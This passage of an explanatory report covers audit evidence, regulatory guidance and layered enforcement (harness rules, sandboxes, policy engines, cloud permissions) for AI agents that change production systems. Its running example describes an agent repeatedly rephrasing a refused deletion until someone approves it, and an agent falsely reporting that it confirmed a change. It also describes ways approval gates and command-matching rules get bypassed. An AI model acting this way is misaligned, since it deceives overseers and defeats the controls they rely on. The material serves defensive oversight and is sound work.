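NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI through overlays, which are selections of controls tailored to one kind of technology. It published a concept paper for the project, then called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in August 2025. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, records that the project was renamed on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The abbreviation is now COSIS. The new name doesn't extend the project to more powerful systems, and NIST did not change its earlier documents.

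The page lists five proposed use cases, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems, but offers no draft overlay for either. The most advanced use case is predictive AI, for which NIST released an annotated outline for discussion in January 2026. A federal agency that runs a shell agent today therefore has to work out for itself how the ordinary controls apply.

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence addressed a narrower problem in the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposes a project on how organisations can identify agents, limit what they may do and trace their actions back to a person, and it invited comments until early April. The project could help with the company's self-approval rule, which depends on knowing which engineer started a task. But a concept paper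 creates no duties, and NIST doesn't mention this one among the overlay project's updates.

### Financial firms in Britain

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms. On 19 October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the collection has 20 short case studies and is relevant to regulated firms that build, buy or use AI in regulated activities, operations or governance. It also covers tools that suppliers embed in other products. So if the company were a payment firm, the collection could cover its backup agent, even though no customer ever deals with the agent.

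The publication creates no new requirements, but firms must still follow the FCA's existing rules. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers, and the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable for their areas. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to compare their AI policies and procedures with the publication, because its release suggests that supervisors will ask about AI more often. Senior managers need to understand enough to challenge what their staff tell them, but they don't need to be technical experts.

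The FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents so they can monitor and manage them, as Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports. It also wants accountability, escalation routes and compliance controls in place before a firm deploys more autonomous systems. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms deployed their tools before putting these in place, then had no clear way to escalate problems that arose. Others had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation.

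The FCA warns that manual review can give a firm false comfort while the underlying problem remains, and Lewis Silkin adds that the regulator sees a danger of oversight turning into box-ticking. Mondaq explains that if people often have to step in to prevent bad outcomes, the firm should consider changing the model or how it is used. An engineer at the company who refuses the same kind of backup command every week has found a fault that someone should fix, so the policy could require the agent's owner to look into repeated refusals.

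The FCA's most relevant work on access is a September 2026 review of how firms use frontier AI (the most capable models) in cyber security. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the review's examples of guardrails include restricting what a model may do, having a person approve the riskier actions, and controlling who or what can reach sensitive systems and data. These examples are close to the company's own arrangements, but they lack the detail an engineer would need to decide which actions are riskier.

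The record-keeping expectations may grow. On the day of the October publication, an FCA official said in a speech that firms' incident reporting must extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A near-miss at the company might be a command to delete customer records that the second engineer refused just in time. An ordinary incident log would probably omit it because nothing went wrong. The FCA also plans to work with industry and AI developers on a framework for agents in finance, covering their identity and the authority people delegate to them.

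In late November the FCA added a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. It is mostly about agents that deal with consumers' money, but one expectation applies more widely. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, regulated firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks follow, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. Firms keep that responsibility when they buy the system from a supplier. Technology providers may themselves need FCA authorisation if their agents do regulated work such as making payments, regardless of how the business describes itself.

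### Advice from security agencies and Singapore

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies is not binding. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency and one of the six, announced it on 1 May 2026 as a set of recommendations. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry. Its parts on design and development are mainly for companies that build agents, and the part on operation is for vendors and the organisations that run agents.

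Under the guidance, a person should approve high-impact actions before they happen, such as system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (sending data out of the organisation's network). The company's approval table lets the agent act freely in the test account. If that account holds a copy of real customer data, the agent could send it to an outside address without anyone's approval, so the table needs a separate row for outgoing data.

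The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend issuing credentials only when an agent needs them for a privileged action, and checking authority again at each request. Some systems check only once, at startup, so an attacker who later takes over a component can use the permission granted then.

The agencies want tool use logged in human-readable form, and they recommend checking it against documented security policies, which assumes the organisation already has them. They also acknowledge that an agent's long chains of reasoning produce very large and repetitive logs. A policy of logging everything may therefore leave reviewers with more text than they can use. The company's clause avoids this for production changes by listing the few facts required about each one.

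The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed up on 24 July with a shorter notice. It says oversight may include live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour, logs of actions and their outcomes, and a way to halt an agent, but it does not require them. It refers readers to the joint guidance for detail.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It advises them to limit each agent's tools and data, give agents traceable identities, and define when a person must approve an action, especially an irreversible one. It also advises them to monitor agents after deployment and divide responsibility clearly among developers, vendors and users.

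Under Singapore's framework, organisations should check periodically that human oversight still works. The company's policy does not include this check. It requires an acceptance for each production change, but not a check on whether engineers have started accepting everything. The company could find out by reviewing refusals each year or by occasionally submitting a deliberately faulty request.

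The law does not require companies to follow either document, but a customer can make the advice binding by writing it into a contract. A regulator investigating an accident may well ask why the company ignored a warning from its own government's security agency.

### American audit measures

Recent American proposals for AI audits mostly concern the companies that develop models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, no one can enforce it in court, and it places no duty on companies that use the signatories' agents.

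Illinois SB 315 also applies to developers, specifically large developers of frontier models. California's AB 1405 would instead regulate auditors. Under its 2025 text, the state would enrol people who audit AI systems and give the public a way to report their misconduct. A company might benefit from hiring an enrolled auditor, but the bill wouldn't require it to.

An audit of Anthropic or OpenAI under any of these measures could give a company some information about the model it has bought, but it wouldn't cover the production credential the company gave the agent or whether a second engineer approved the agent's changes.

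## The case for proof of operation: what auditors ask to see

A written policy shows what a company's managers intended. An auditor needs the company's records to find out whether a second engineer approved the agent's changes to production. Auditors treat the approval rule as a control only once they have evidence that engineers followed it, including in weeks when nobody was checking.

Auditors ask for proof of operation because a rule can stop working while the policy document stays the same. Someone may turn the approval gate off during an outage and forget to turn it back on, or a new tool may reach the production account by another route. The document's owner can then go on believing for months that the rule still works.

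HITRUST is an American organisation that certifies companies' information security. When it scores a control, it treats policies and procedures as evidence of the control's design, and implementation, measurement and management as evidence that the control operates.

### From a ticked box to a repeated test

Applied to the company's production rule, the PCAOB's ranking of evidence gives roughly this order, from weakest to strongest:

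1. **A yes/no declaration.** The Home Office checklist for AI-assisted code is an example. A "yes" tells a reviewer what the team believes about itself, or is willing to claim.
2. **A signed policy.** This shows that the rule existed from a certain date and that someone with authority approved it. The engineers may never have read it.
3. **A screenshot.** A picture of the settings page can show the gate switched on. But the company's staff chose the moment and the page, and the picture may come from the test account.
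4. **Exported configuration.** A complete file of settings, taken directly from the system, includes exemptions that a screenshot can leave out. If the file comes with a history of changes, the auditor can also see whether someone switched the gate off for two weeks.
5. **Matched approval and action records.** The auditor compares what engineers approved with what the cloud provider recorded.
6. **A test the auditor repeats.** The auditor has the agent attempt a harmless production change without approval, then tries again using a second login that belongs to the engineer who started the task.

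The order is only approximate, because the last two kinds of evidence show different things. A repeated test in December shows that the gate works then, but a careful auditor would also want matched records, which can reveal that nobody used the gate in March.

### One requirement, five levels

HITRUST's AI security assessment includes a requirement close to the company's production rule. The application's design must let human operators evaluate the model's outputs before relying on them and, if they think it necessary, intervene in actions the model initiates, such as sending emails or modifying records.

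In the fuller version of the assessment, the assessor can score the requirement at five levels, which carry different numbers of points:

| Level | Points | What the assessor examines | What the company could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 15 | Whether a policy covers both parts of the requirement | The clause that makes approval mandatory |
| Procedure | 20 | Whether staff have steps for carrying out each part | Instructions for reviewing and refusing a command |
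| Implemented | 40 | Whether people can in fact evaluate outputs and intervene, using a sample where possible | An engineer refusing a command while the assessor watches |
| Measured | 10 | Whether the organisation checks that both parts work, and who does the checking | A weekly count of production changes without approval |
| Managed | 15 | How often the organisation puts the problems it finds through a process for dealing with risk | A ticket for each unapproved change, with a manager's decision |

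HITRUST (2019) introduced these weights so that implementation would count for at least twice as much as any other level. They appear to be current. HITRUST (2026) lists no changes to the weights for its May release, and *Crowe Quarterly Update on HITRUST* (Del Giudice and Pistiner, 2026) describes recent updates as no major shift in how HITRUST assesses organisations. *HITRUST scoring 101*, a guide from the accounting firm Wipfli, gives the same five figures.

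At the policy level, HITRUST's *PRISMA Maturity Levels* says the policy has to formally require the measure. A sentence encouraging engineers to look over the agent's commands wouldn't be enough.

The measured level is the hardest to score well on. Under HITRUST's scoring rubric (2023), full points require someone independent of whoever runs the control to track a figure over time against a stated limit. At the company, an internal auditor could count unapproved production changes each week against a limit of zero. If the head of platform engineering had her own team do the counting, the company could earn at most 75% of the points for this level.

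The company also had to write its policy well before the assessment, because HITRUST requires new policies and procedures to have been in place for 60 days before testing and newly implemented controls to have operated for 90 days.

### When nobody has written the policy down

HITRUST accepts an undocumented policy or procedure if the people who must follow it understand it well and follow it consistently. An assessor can check this by interviewing staff and comparing their answers with what they do. In one example in HITRUST's *Rubric Scoring*, staff disagree about what to do when encrypting a device isn't reasonable, and testing shows no consistent practice, so the organisation gets no credit for an unwritten rule.

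Accepting unwritten rules fits the auditors' position, since consistent behaviour is good evidence that a rule exists. But an unwritten policy can earn at most 25% of the available points, or 3.75 out of 15.

The weights allow a comparison of three imaginary organisations:

- The first has perfect policies and procedures but has implemented nothing. It scores 15 + 20 = 35.
- The second follows its rules perfectly but has written nothing down and measures nothing. It scores 3.75 + 5 + 40 = 48.75.
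- The third has perfect documents and perfect implementation but no measurement. It scores 15 + 20 + 40 = 75.

HITRUST (2024) requires an average score of at least 62 across all applicable AI security requirements for its fuller certificate, called ai2, so only the third organisation would pass if it scored the same on each requirement. Documents alone still earn more than half the points needed, which seems generous.

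Because the pass mark is an average, an organisation could score 35 on human intervention and still pass by scoring higher on other requirements. A customer who cares about this requirement should ask for its individual score. HITRUST has separate rules on when a weakness requires a corrective action plan.

The simpler certificate, ai1, puts even more weight on implementation. According to HITRUST (2024), assessors have to score only the implemented level, and the pass mark is 83. The first organisation would therefore score zero on ai1.

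Neither certificate is available to organisations that only use someone else's AI product, so the company probably couldn't obtain one for its backup agent. The requirement is also weaker than the company's production rule, which requires evidence of actual approvals. The certificate requirement is only that people be able to intervene, so an unused stop button might satisfy it.

HITRUST's worked example on change management comes closer. The assessor samples ten changes to an application, its operating system and its database, and finds that engineers approved three. They approved one of ten network changes. The organisation's policies still earn full marks and its procedures 75%, while implementation earns 25%. With the current weights, that comes to 15 + 15 + 10 = 40 points, and 30 of those come from documents.

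### One date or a whole period

A SOC 2 Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion as of one date, while a Type 2 report covers a period and describes the accountant's tests and their results.

Suppose the company installs its approval gate in early June and receives a Type 1 report dated 30 June. A customer who reads it learns that the gate's design was suitable on that day. If an engineer switches the gate off on 2 July, the report is still accurate but of little use to the customer. For a Type 2 report covering July to December, the accountant would need evidence from throughout the six months and might notice that the gate was off.

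A company that has just started using agents has no history to test, so a Type 1 report is a reasonable first step. The phrase "SOC 2 compliant" on a website doesn't show which type of report the company has, so customers need to ask.

They should also check the report's age. HITRUST lets an assessor rely on another auditor's work only if the report is at most one year old. The year is counted from the end of the period the report covers, or from the report date if it describes a single point in time.

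### Finding 12 unapproved changes among 400

A Type 2 report is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Suppose the cloud provider's log shows 400 changes to the production account over a year, and the company has approval records for 388. The other 12 went ahead without approval.

The auditor first needs a population, the complete set of events from which to draw a sample. If the company supplies its approval records, the auditor can sample 25 of them, or read all 388, and still miss the 12 unapproved changes, because those records cover only approved changes. The auditor has to start from the provider's list of changes to check whether each one had an approval.

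Starting from the right list may still not be enough. If the auditor picks 25 of the 400 changes at random, the chance that the first is an approved one is 388/400. For the second it is 387/399, and so on. The chance of missing all 12 is:

(388/400) × (387/399) × … × (364/376) ≈ 0.46

So nearly half of such samples would contain no unapproved change. A sample of 25 is realistic because it is the minimum HITRUST sets for a control that people operate as needed, when the population is 250 or more. The auditor would need to look at about 88 changes to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 12 unapproved changes.

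The odds can be worse if the auditor samples days. HITRUST's minimum for a daily control is 25 days. If the company treated its approval check as a daily control and all 12 changes happened on one night in March, a random sample of 25 days from the year would miss that night 93% of the time.

Automated controls need even less testing. HITRUST lets an assessor test one case if they also check the configuration and confirm that the system behaves accordingly. This makes sense for software that treats every command alike. But if the 12 changes were made with an old key on an engineer's laptop, they bypassed the gate, and a single test of the gate would still pass.

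Comparing the two lists finds all 12, however they occurred. The auditor exports every production change from the provider's log and every approval from the company's records, then looks for changes without an approval and approvals without a change. An approval without a change may mean that the command failed or expired before it ran, but a command that ran and left no trace in the provider's log suggests that the log is incomplete.

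Matching the two lists takes some preparation. One approved command might delete 30 disks, which the provider could record as 30 events, so the company needs a way to group them. It also needs a reference number that appears in both lists. With some providers, the company can put the approval's number in the name of the agent's temporary login session, which the provider then records with each action. Without a shared number, the auditor has to match by time and wording, which gets unreliable when several agents work at once.

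Someone then has to explain the 12 changes. They make up 3% of the total, and an auditor may accept some deviations. But if all 12 were made with the old laptop key, the design is at fault despite the low percentage, because anyone holding the key could bypass the company's gate again.

After the company revokes the key, the auditor should return to check that the fix worked. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* ask auditors to confirm that an organisation has verified its fixes after deploying them. The auditor could try the old key and repeat the comparison for the following month.

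Sampling is still useful for questions that a computer can't settle by comparing lists. The auditor might choose 25 of the 388 approvals and ask each approver what they looked at and why they approved the request. The auditor might start with any engineer who approved every request all year, since that record can be a warning sign.

### What an approval record needs

A usable approval record lets an auditor match the approval to a change and check it against each condition in the policy. For the company's production rule, it would include:

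- a reference number that the provider's log also contains
- the agent, its model and the version of its settings
- the engineer who started the task, and any other agent that passed it on
- the account, the resource and its state before the change
- the exact command, and the credential the agent used to run it
- what the approver saw
- the approver's name and decision, when they made it, and the reason for any refusal
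- the version of the policy that applied, and any exception in force
- when the command ran and what happened

Without the times of approval and execution, for example, the auditor can't check the 30-minute limit.

The company should also keep records of refused and expired requests. If an engineer refuses a command that deletes old backups, and the agent keeps proposing it in different words until a tired colleague accepts, a log of acceptances alone would show one ordinary approval.

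In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) proposed similar records in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. The records would cover the agent's inputs and outputs, each tool call with its results, the identities and permissions used, and any approvals, overrides and exceptions. AIUC develops a certification standard for agents called AIUC-1 and disclosed a commercial interest in the use of outside assessments.

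AIUC recommends relying on these records over the model's own account of its reasoning (its "chain of thought"). The FSB's draft report had suggested logging that reasoning in some cases, though an annex warned that the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took. At the company, the agent might write that it had "confirmed the change with the engineer on duty". An auditor should treat this as a claim and look for the approval.

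### Putting the evidence together

A reviewer has to judge the whole arrangement, and approval records cover only one rule. For AI uses that an institution considers material or high-risk, AIUC suggests a package of evidence that includes the system's purpose and boundary, the versions of the model and other components, the tools and permissions, the points where people give approval, and the owner of each control.

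The package then adds test methods, acceptance criteria, results and limitations, followed by problems found, fixes, retests, and exceptions with their expiry dates. It also covers monitoring, including near-misses and times when staff overrode the system, and ends with a decision to approve, restrict, suspend or retire the system.

AIUC's hypothetical example covers one risk, an agent making an unauthorised refund. The institution supplies the settings that limit the agent's tools and transactions, along with records of its tool calls. An independent tester then has the agent attempt refunds it isn't allowed to make. The final report gives the results, any fixes and the remaining risk, and the institution decides whether to accept that risk.

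The company could assemble the same kind of file for its production rule. The risk would be an unreviewed deletion, and the evidence would include the gate's exported settings, the comparison of 400 changes with 388 approvals, and the auditor's attempt to bypass the gate. Including the 12 unapproved changes and the revoked key would make the file more credible than if it listed no problems.

AIUC also argues that certificates covering the model or its vendor can't show that a particular deployment is under control. This is right, even though AIUC would benefit from more assessments of individual deployments. AIUC made its proposal in a consultation, so financial firms don't have to follow it.

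### When the log cannot answer the question

Even a long and detailed log may not allow an auditor to decide whether someone broke a rule. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what an auditor needs from an agent's records, and write the auditor's verdict as:

V = ⟨s, c, ν, r, σ⟩

For one of the company's production changes, *s* is the action, such as deleting a disk. The context *c* includes earlier attempts, refusals and approvals. The finding ν records whether the action complied with the policy. The responsible party *r* may be a chain from an engineer through one or more agents to a tool, and σ is the record's protection against tampering.

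An auditor may also be unable to reach a finding, an outcome Nian and colleagues call undecidable. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant log entries contains, an auditor can't determine whether the agent complied, however many entries there are. As they acknowledge, this isn't a deep result, but it's useful. If the company's log never records which engineer started a task, keeping it for ten years won't help an auditor check for self-approval.

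A change with no approval breaks the company's production rule regardless of who started the task. Taken literally, though, the result would make the entire rule undecidable because of that one missing field. The company can avoid this problem by splitting its clause into separate checks for whether an approval exists, who gave it and when.

The method covers only rules that a machine can check from recorded facts. Nian and colleagues leave open how to handle rules that require someone to judge the content, such as "do not disclose information that could identify a customer".

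### Complete, unaltered and still there

An auditor who finds no entry for an event has to ask whether the event didn't happen or wasn't logged. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each stage of a task, so that auditors can notice a missing stage. They treat measuring such gaps as an open problem.

Auditors usually deal with this by comparing one source with another. In one example in HITRUST's *Rubric Scoring*, the assessor compares a system-generated list of mobile devices with an inventory that an earlier test had found complete. At the company, the auditor could make five different kinds of harmless change in production, with the owner's permission, and check that all five appear in the provider's log. They should also confirm that the log covers every region and service the agent can reach, because some providers record certain events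 only if the customer asks.

A complete log is no use if someone can edit it. Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering in four levels:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- **Level 1:** the system only adds entries, and nobody can delete or reorder them.
- **Level 2:** each entry contains a hash of the one before, a short code computed from its contents. Changing an old entry breaks the link to those that follow.
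- **Level 3:** the system also signs entries with a secret key, so an outsider can verify them without trusting the system that stores them.

At Level 2, someone who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recompute every later hash, unless the company has stored a recent hash elsewhere. Signing helps only if the agent and its administrators can't use the key.

None of this makes a log complete. The company's approval log could be signed and intact and still omit the 12 unapproved changes, because nobody submitted them for approval.

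HITRUST's time limits can help the company decide how long to keep its records. When people operate a control as needed, the population has to cover at least 90 days and at most a year before the test. An assessor may then spend up to 90 days on fieldwork, so a company that expects a review of a full year should keep its records for at least 15 months. This applies to both logs, since a year of approvals is of limited use if the provider's list of changes covers only the last quarter.

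Longer retention increases the risk of exposing sensitive data, because commands and their results can contain customers' names or even passwords. Privacy law may also require a company to keep less. Nian and colleagues mention redaction and restricted access as possible solutions, but they haven't established which methods would leave enough evidence for an audit. For the production rule, the company could keep the approver's name and the exact command for the full period and delete bulky output sooner.

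### What the experiments in *Auditable Agents* found

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results. In the first, a program scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, rating 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

These results bear only indirectly on audits, because a project whose tools accept unchecked input could still keep excellent logs. That weakens the argument that such tools can't produce trustworthy records. The program also placed only 134 of the findings in its highest confidence tier.

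The second set is more relevant to the company. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes signed, hash-linked records. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Collecting good evidence therefore needn't slow an agent noticeably, although waiting for a second engineer may.

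Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent made each call, but not always the full chain of people and agents behind it. The company would have to add the name of the engineer who started the task.

The third set concerns missing logs. The researchers hid a statistical signal in the text that several cooperating agents produced, then tried to identify which agent wrote each part. With all names removed, their method correctly attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of the text, against at most 4.2% for the methods they compared it with. That would still leave most of the text without a correct author, and the method can't establish whether anyone approved a command.

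Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all three sets rely on their own tools, that they looked only at open-source systems, and that they haven't fully audited a working agent. The results make it plausible that companies can keep records of this quality at low cost, but the study doesn't address how many already do.

### What a clean record leaves open

There is less evidence that auditing makes companies safer than that it finds faults. HITRUST advertises a 99.62% breach-free rate among the environments it has certified, but without a figure for similar organisations that never sought a certificate, a reader can't tell how much the certificate contributed. HITRUST also cites a Forrester paper reporting that companies with the most mature identity management had about half as many breaches as the least mature. Centrify, which sold identity management software, published that paper. Companies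 that manage identities well may also be more careful in other ways.

A clean record also describes the agent only as it was at the time. If the vendor replaces the model in January, last year's approvals still show that the engineers followed the approval process, but they are weaker evidence about what the new model will attempt. AIUC recommends a targeted reassessment after such a change.

Records work best for rules that leave a trace each time someone follows them, such as the approval rule. They are much less useful for prohibitions. For example, the company forbids its agent to turn off logging. An auditor would see a year without any such event whether software made it impossible or nothing prevented it and the agent never tried.

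## The case for rules enforced by software

Many security engineers would enforce the ban on turning off logging by removing the agent's permission to do it. In their view, a rule an agent can break is only advice, even if someone senior signed it and the records show no violations. A new model or a planted instruction may lead the agent to run a command it has never tried before.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) take a similar position in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. They distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent chooses whether to consult the rule-checking software, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing through that software. They accept that voluntary compliance improves behaviour, but they don't count it as governance.

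The company could put its production rule in any of five places. From weakest to strongest, these are an instruction to the model, a permission rule in the harness, an operating-system sandbox, a policy engine, and the cloud provider's permissions.

### Instructions to the model

Telling the model to ask before it changes production makes a forbidden change less likely, but as Kaptein and colleagues point out, nothing stops the change if the model proposes it anyway.

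Instructions are still worth writing because they can make an agent less likely to attempt forbidden changes. The agent then wastes less time on refused attempts, and the other layers have fewer to catch. Instructions can also express loose preferences that would be hard to write as permissions, such as choosing the smallest change that fixes the fault.

### Permission rules in the harness

In Claude Code, an administrator can write rules that deny a tool call, require a person's approval for it or allow it. The harness checks the rules in that order and applies the first match, so a broad denial overrides a narrower permission. If the company denies all use of the cloud provider's command-line program, an engineer can't add an exception for one harmless command.

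Rules are most dependable when they name a whole tool. If an administrator denies the shell tool, Claude Code stops offering it to the model. Denying particular shell commands is less dependable because Claude Code compares the rule with the text of the command. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form of the command the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

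Any product that matches command text can miss commands that do what the policy forbids, such as deleting a database. The shell is a programming language, so many different commands can have the same effect, and a command may start a script whose contents don't appear in the line the harness checks. Whoever writes the rule has to predict all of these forms, and a model may use one they missed without trying to get round the rule.

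A limit on the credential avoids the problem, because the cloud provider checks the operation itself and not the wording that led to it.

If an allow rule fails to match a harmless command, an engineer gets an unnecessary prompt, but if a deny rule fails to match a harmful one, the command may run. So the company can reasonably use text rules to reduce prompts in the test account, but it shouldn't rely on them to protect production.

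### Operating-system sandboxes

A sandbox limits the files and network addresses that a command can reach. The operating system applies these limits to the command and any process it starts, however the command is worded. The company could use a sandbox to stop the agent's commands from reading a file that holds a production key, even through a script.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask first, according to OpenAI. By default, Codex has no network access and can typically touch only the current workspace (OpenAI, *Agent approvals & security*). Users can also choose full access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts, but an organisation can rule that out centrally. OpenAI's own requirements file, shown in *Running Codex safely*, permits only a read-only sandbox or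 one that can write to the workspace. The company's network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Claude Code has different defaults. Its sandbox is off until someone turns it on. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, unless an administrator has configured it to exit instead. The sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in file tools or the local programs that connect Claude Code to outside services. Claude may also propose rerunning a blocked command without the sandbox, though administrators can turn this option off. A policy that says only "agents run in a sandbox" could therefore describe quite different protection in the two products, so it should name the required settings.

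A sandbox also does little about traffic it permits. The agent has to reach the cloud provider to repair the backup, and a sandbox that filters by address can't distinguish a request to read a schedule from a request to delete a disk. Anthropic cautions that any permitted network route can leak data the agent can read.

### Policy engines

A policy engine is a program that checks each proposed action against machine-readable rules, known as policy as code, and returns a decision. Open Policy Agent (OPA) and Cedar are two examples. Because an engine sits between the agent and its tools, the company can give it facts that a sandbox lacks, such as who started the task and who approved the command. This makes it the natural place to enforce the ban on self-approval.

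An engine can check only the actions that reach it. The old laptop key that bypassed the company's approval gate would bypass an engine too. An engine also has the same difficulty with a line of shell text as the harness does. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that if a model writes a script and runs it as one step, the engine can't detect a violation inside the script unless the surrounding system reports each operation separately.

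The company could reduce this problem by giving the agent a dedicated tool for production changes, with separate fields for the operation, the resource and the new value, and by keeping production credentials out of the shell. It also has to decide what happens if the engine fails. Blocking all agents would leave the backup unrepaired, but letting them continue would leave every rule unenforced. Where a regulator requires guarantees, Kaptein and colleagues accept only blocking.

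### The cloud provider's permissions

In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a new identity starts with no permissions. Administrators attach policies that allow particular operations on particular resources, and an explicit denial overrides any permission. A company with several accounts can also set service control policies, which grant nothing but limit what identities in those accounts may do. If such a policy blocks turning off logging, even an administrator of the production account can't give the agent the right to do it. Service control policies don't apply to the organisation's management account, so the company should keep its agents out of it.

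AWS blocks a forbidden request whether it comes from the harness, a script or a person's laptop. The old key would still work if it belonged to an identity with production rights. To prevent that, the company could deny production changes to every identity except those on a short list that includes the one it uses for approved changes.

AWS has much less information about the circumstances of the request. It has no record of what the engineer asked for or whether a colleague read the command before accepting it. A reviewer therefore needs evidence from several layers, each of which is incomplete.

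| Where the rule sits | What a reviewer can export | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The file and its history | Whether the model follows it |
| Harness rules | The rules on each machine and the file each came from | Commands that the patterns fail to match |
| Sandbox | The settings, and the result of a harmless command that the sandbox should block | Tools that run outside the sandbox |
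| Policy engine | The rules, their versions and a log of decisions | Actions that never reached the engine |
| Cloud permissions | The policies on each identity, the organisation-wide denials and the log of requests | Whether a second engineer approved a permitted change |

The reviewer should test the sandbox by having the agent run the command, because commands that a person types in Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox.

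### The production clause as code

A policy engine could hold the company's production clause in roughly this form:

```
Refuse anything that no rule below allows.
A DENY rule always beats an ALLOW rule.

ALLOW the agent to read in production
  IF the resource holds no customer records or passwords

ALLOW the agent to create, alter or delete in production
  IF an approval names this exact command
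  AND the approver is on the approvers list
  AND the system knows who started the task
  AND the approver is someone else
  AND the approval is less than 30 minutes old
  AND nobody has used the approval before

DENY the agent any change to permissions or logging
```

The first line, default denial, protects the company when information is missing. Suppose a fault leaves the name of the engineer who started the task blank. One condition of the permission then fails, so the engine blocks the change. If the company had instead banned self-approval in a separate rule, the engine might compare the approver's name with the blank, find no match, and allow the change.

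Giving denials precedence matters when a permission and a denial both apply to the same command. For example, a tired engineer might approve a command that turns off logging. The command would then meet every condition of the second permission, but the denial would still block it.

Once a colleague has accepted a change, the approval system could issue a temporary AWS credential with a policy like this:

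```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "backup:UpdateBackupPlan",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:backup:eu-west-2:111122223333:backup-plan:NIGHTLY",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-01T02:30:00Z"}
    }
  }
}
```

The policy allows one operation, updating one named backup plan, until 2:30 a.m. AWS refuses everything else by default. The ban on changing logging or permissions would go into an organisation-wide deny rule, with an exception for the security engineers who change permissions by hand.

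### What the translation loses

The most serious loss is that the AWS policy doesn't limit the agent to the exact command that was approved. The second engineer approved moving the backup to a different hour, but the policy allows any update to that backup plan, including one that cuts backup retention from 30 days to 7. To prevent this, the approval system could carry out the approved change itself and never give the agent the credential.

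The agent can also use the credential repeatedly until it expires, so an approval is no longer limited to one run. AWS can't check that the approver was a different person from the engineer who started the task, so it relies on the approval system to check this before issuing the credential.

The permission does not cover other parts of the clause. The approval system has to refuse requests that nobody answers within an hour, and the written policy still has to name the owner. When the clause expires, the company should let the permission lapse but keep the denials. If someone deletes the organisation-wide denial that day, any other policy that allows those operations takes effect again.

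### Which rules suit software

Koch's method for translating governance rules into controls helps a company notice such losses before an engineer starts writing code. After rewriting a rule in the seven-part form, the company grades how well software could enforce it while the agent works. The production rule scores well because its condition is precise and mistakes are hard to undo. The grade also depends on whether the harm must be stopped before it happens, how much social or ethical judgement the rule needs, and how clear the evidence would be.

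The company then decides where the rule belongs. It might limit the agent's tools and credentials in advance, check actions as they happen, or audit them later, and people handle the ambiguous cases. Koch applies this to a purchasing agent:

| Requirement | Grade | Main place for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive purchase orders | High | A restricted vendor directory and a check before each order |
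| Purchases above €5,000 need human approval | High | An approval gate |
| The agent uses only systems necessary for purchasing | High to medium | Restricted credentials and checks on particular tools |
| Staff can attribute and replay every change | Medium to high | Logging during the task, then storage and review |
| Supplier rankings are fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | The design of the ranking, audits and human review of exceptions |

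Koch assigned the grades by judgement, without a formula for combining the criteria. The third grade looks generous. Software can restrict an agent to a list of systems, but it can't easily determine which systems a task requires. The backup agent may need only storage at first, then discover that the fault is in the network settings. A list that covers every possible repair gives the agent more access than most repairs need, and a shorter list makes some repairs fail.

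The company can come closer to granting only necessary access by issuing a separate credential for each task, but someone still has to choose what each credential covers. The written policy should therefore keep the word "necessary", and the owner should use it as the standard when reviewing the list of permissions. For example, she could remove any permission the agent hasn't used for 90 days, unless she can say why it will be needed. Koch recommends checking whether a coded rule keeps the meaning of the original rule or narrows it in a misleading way.

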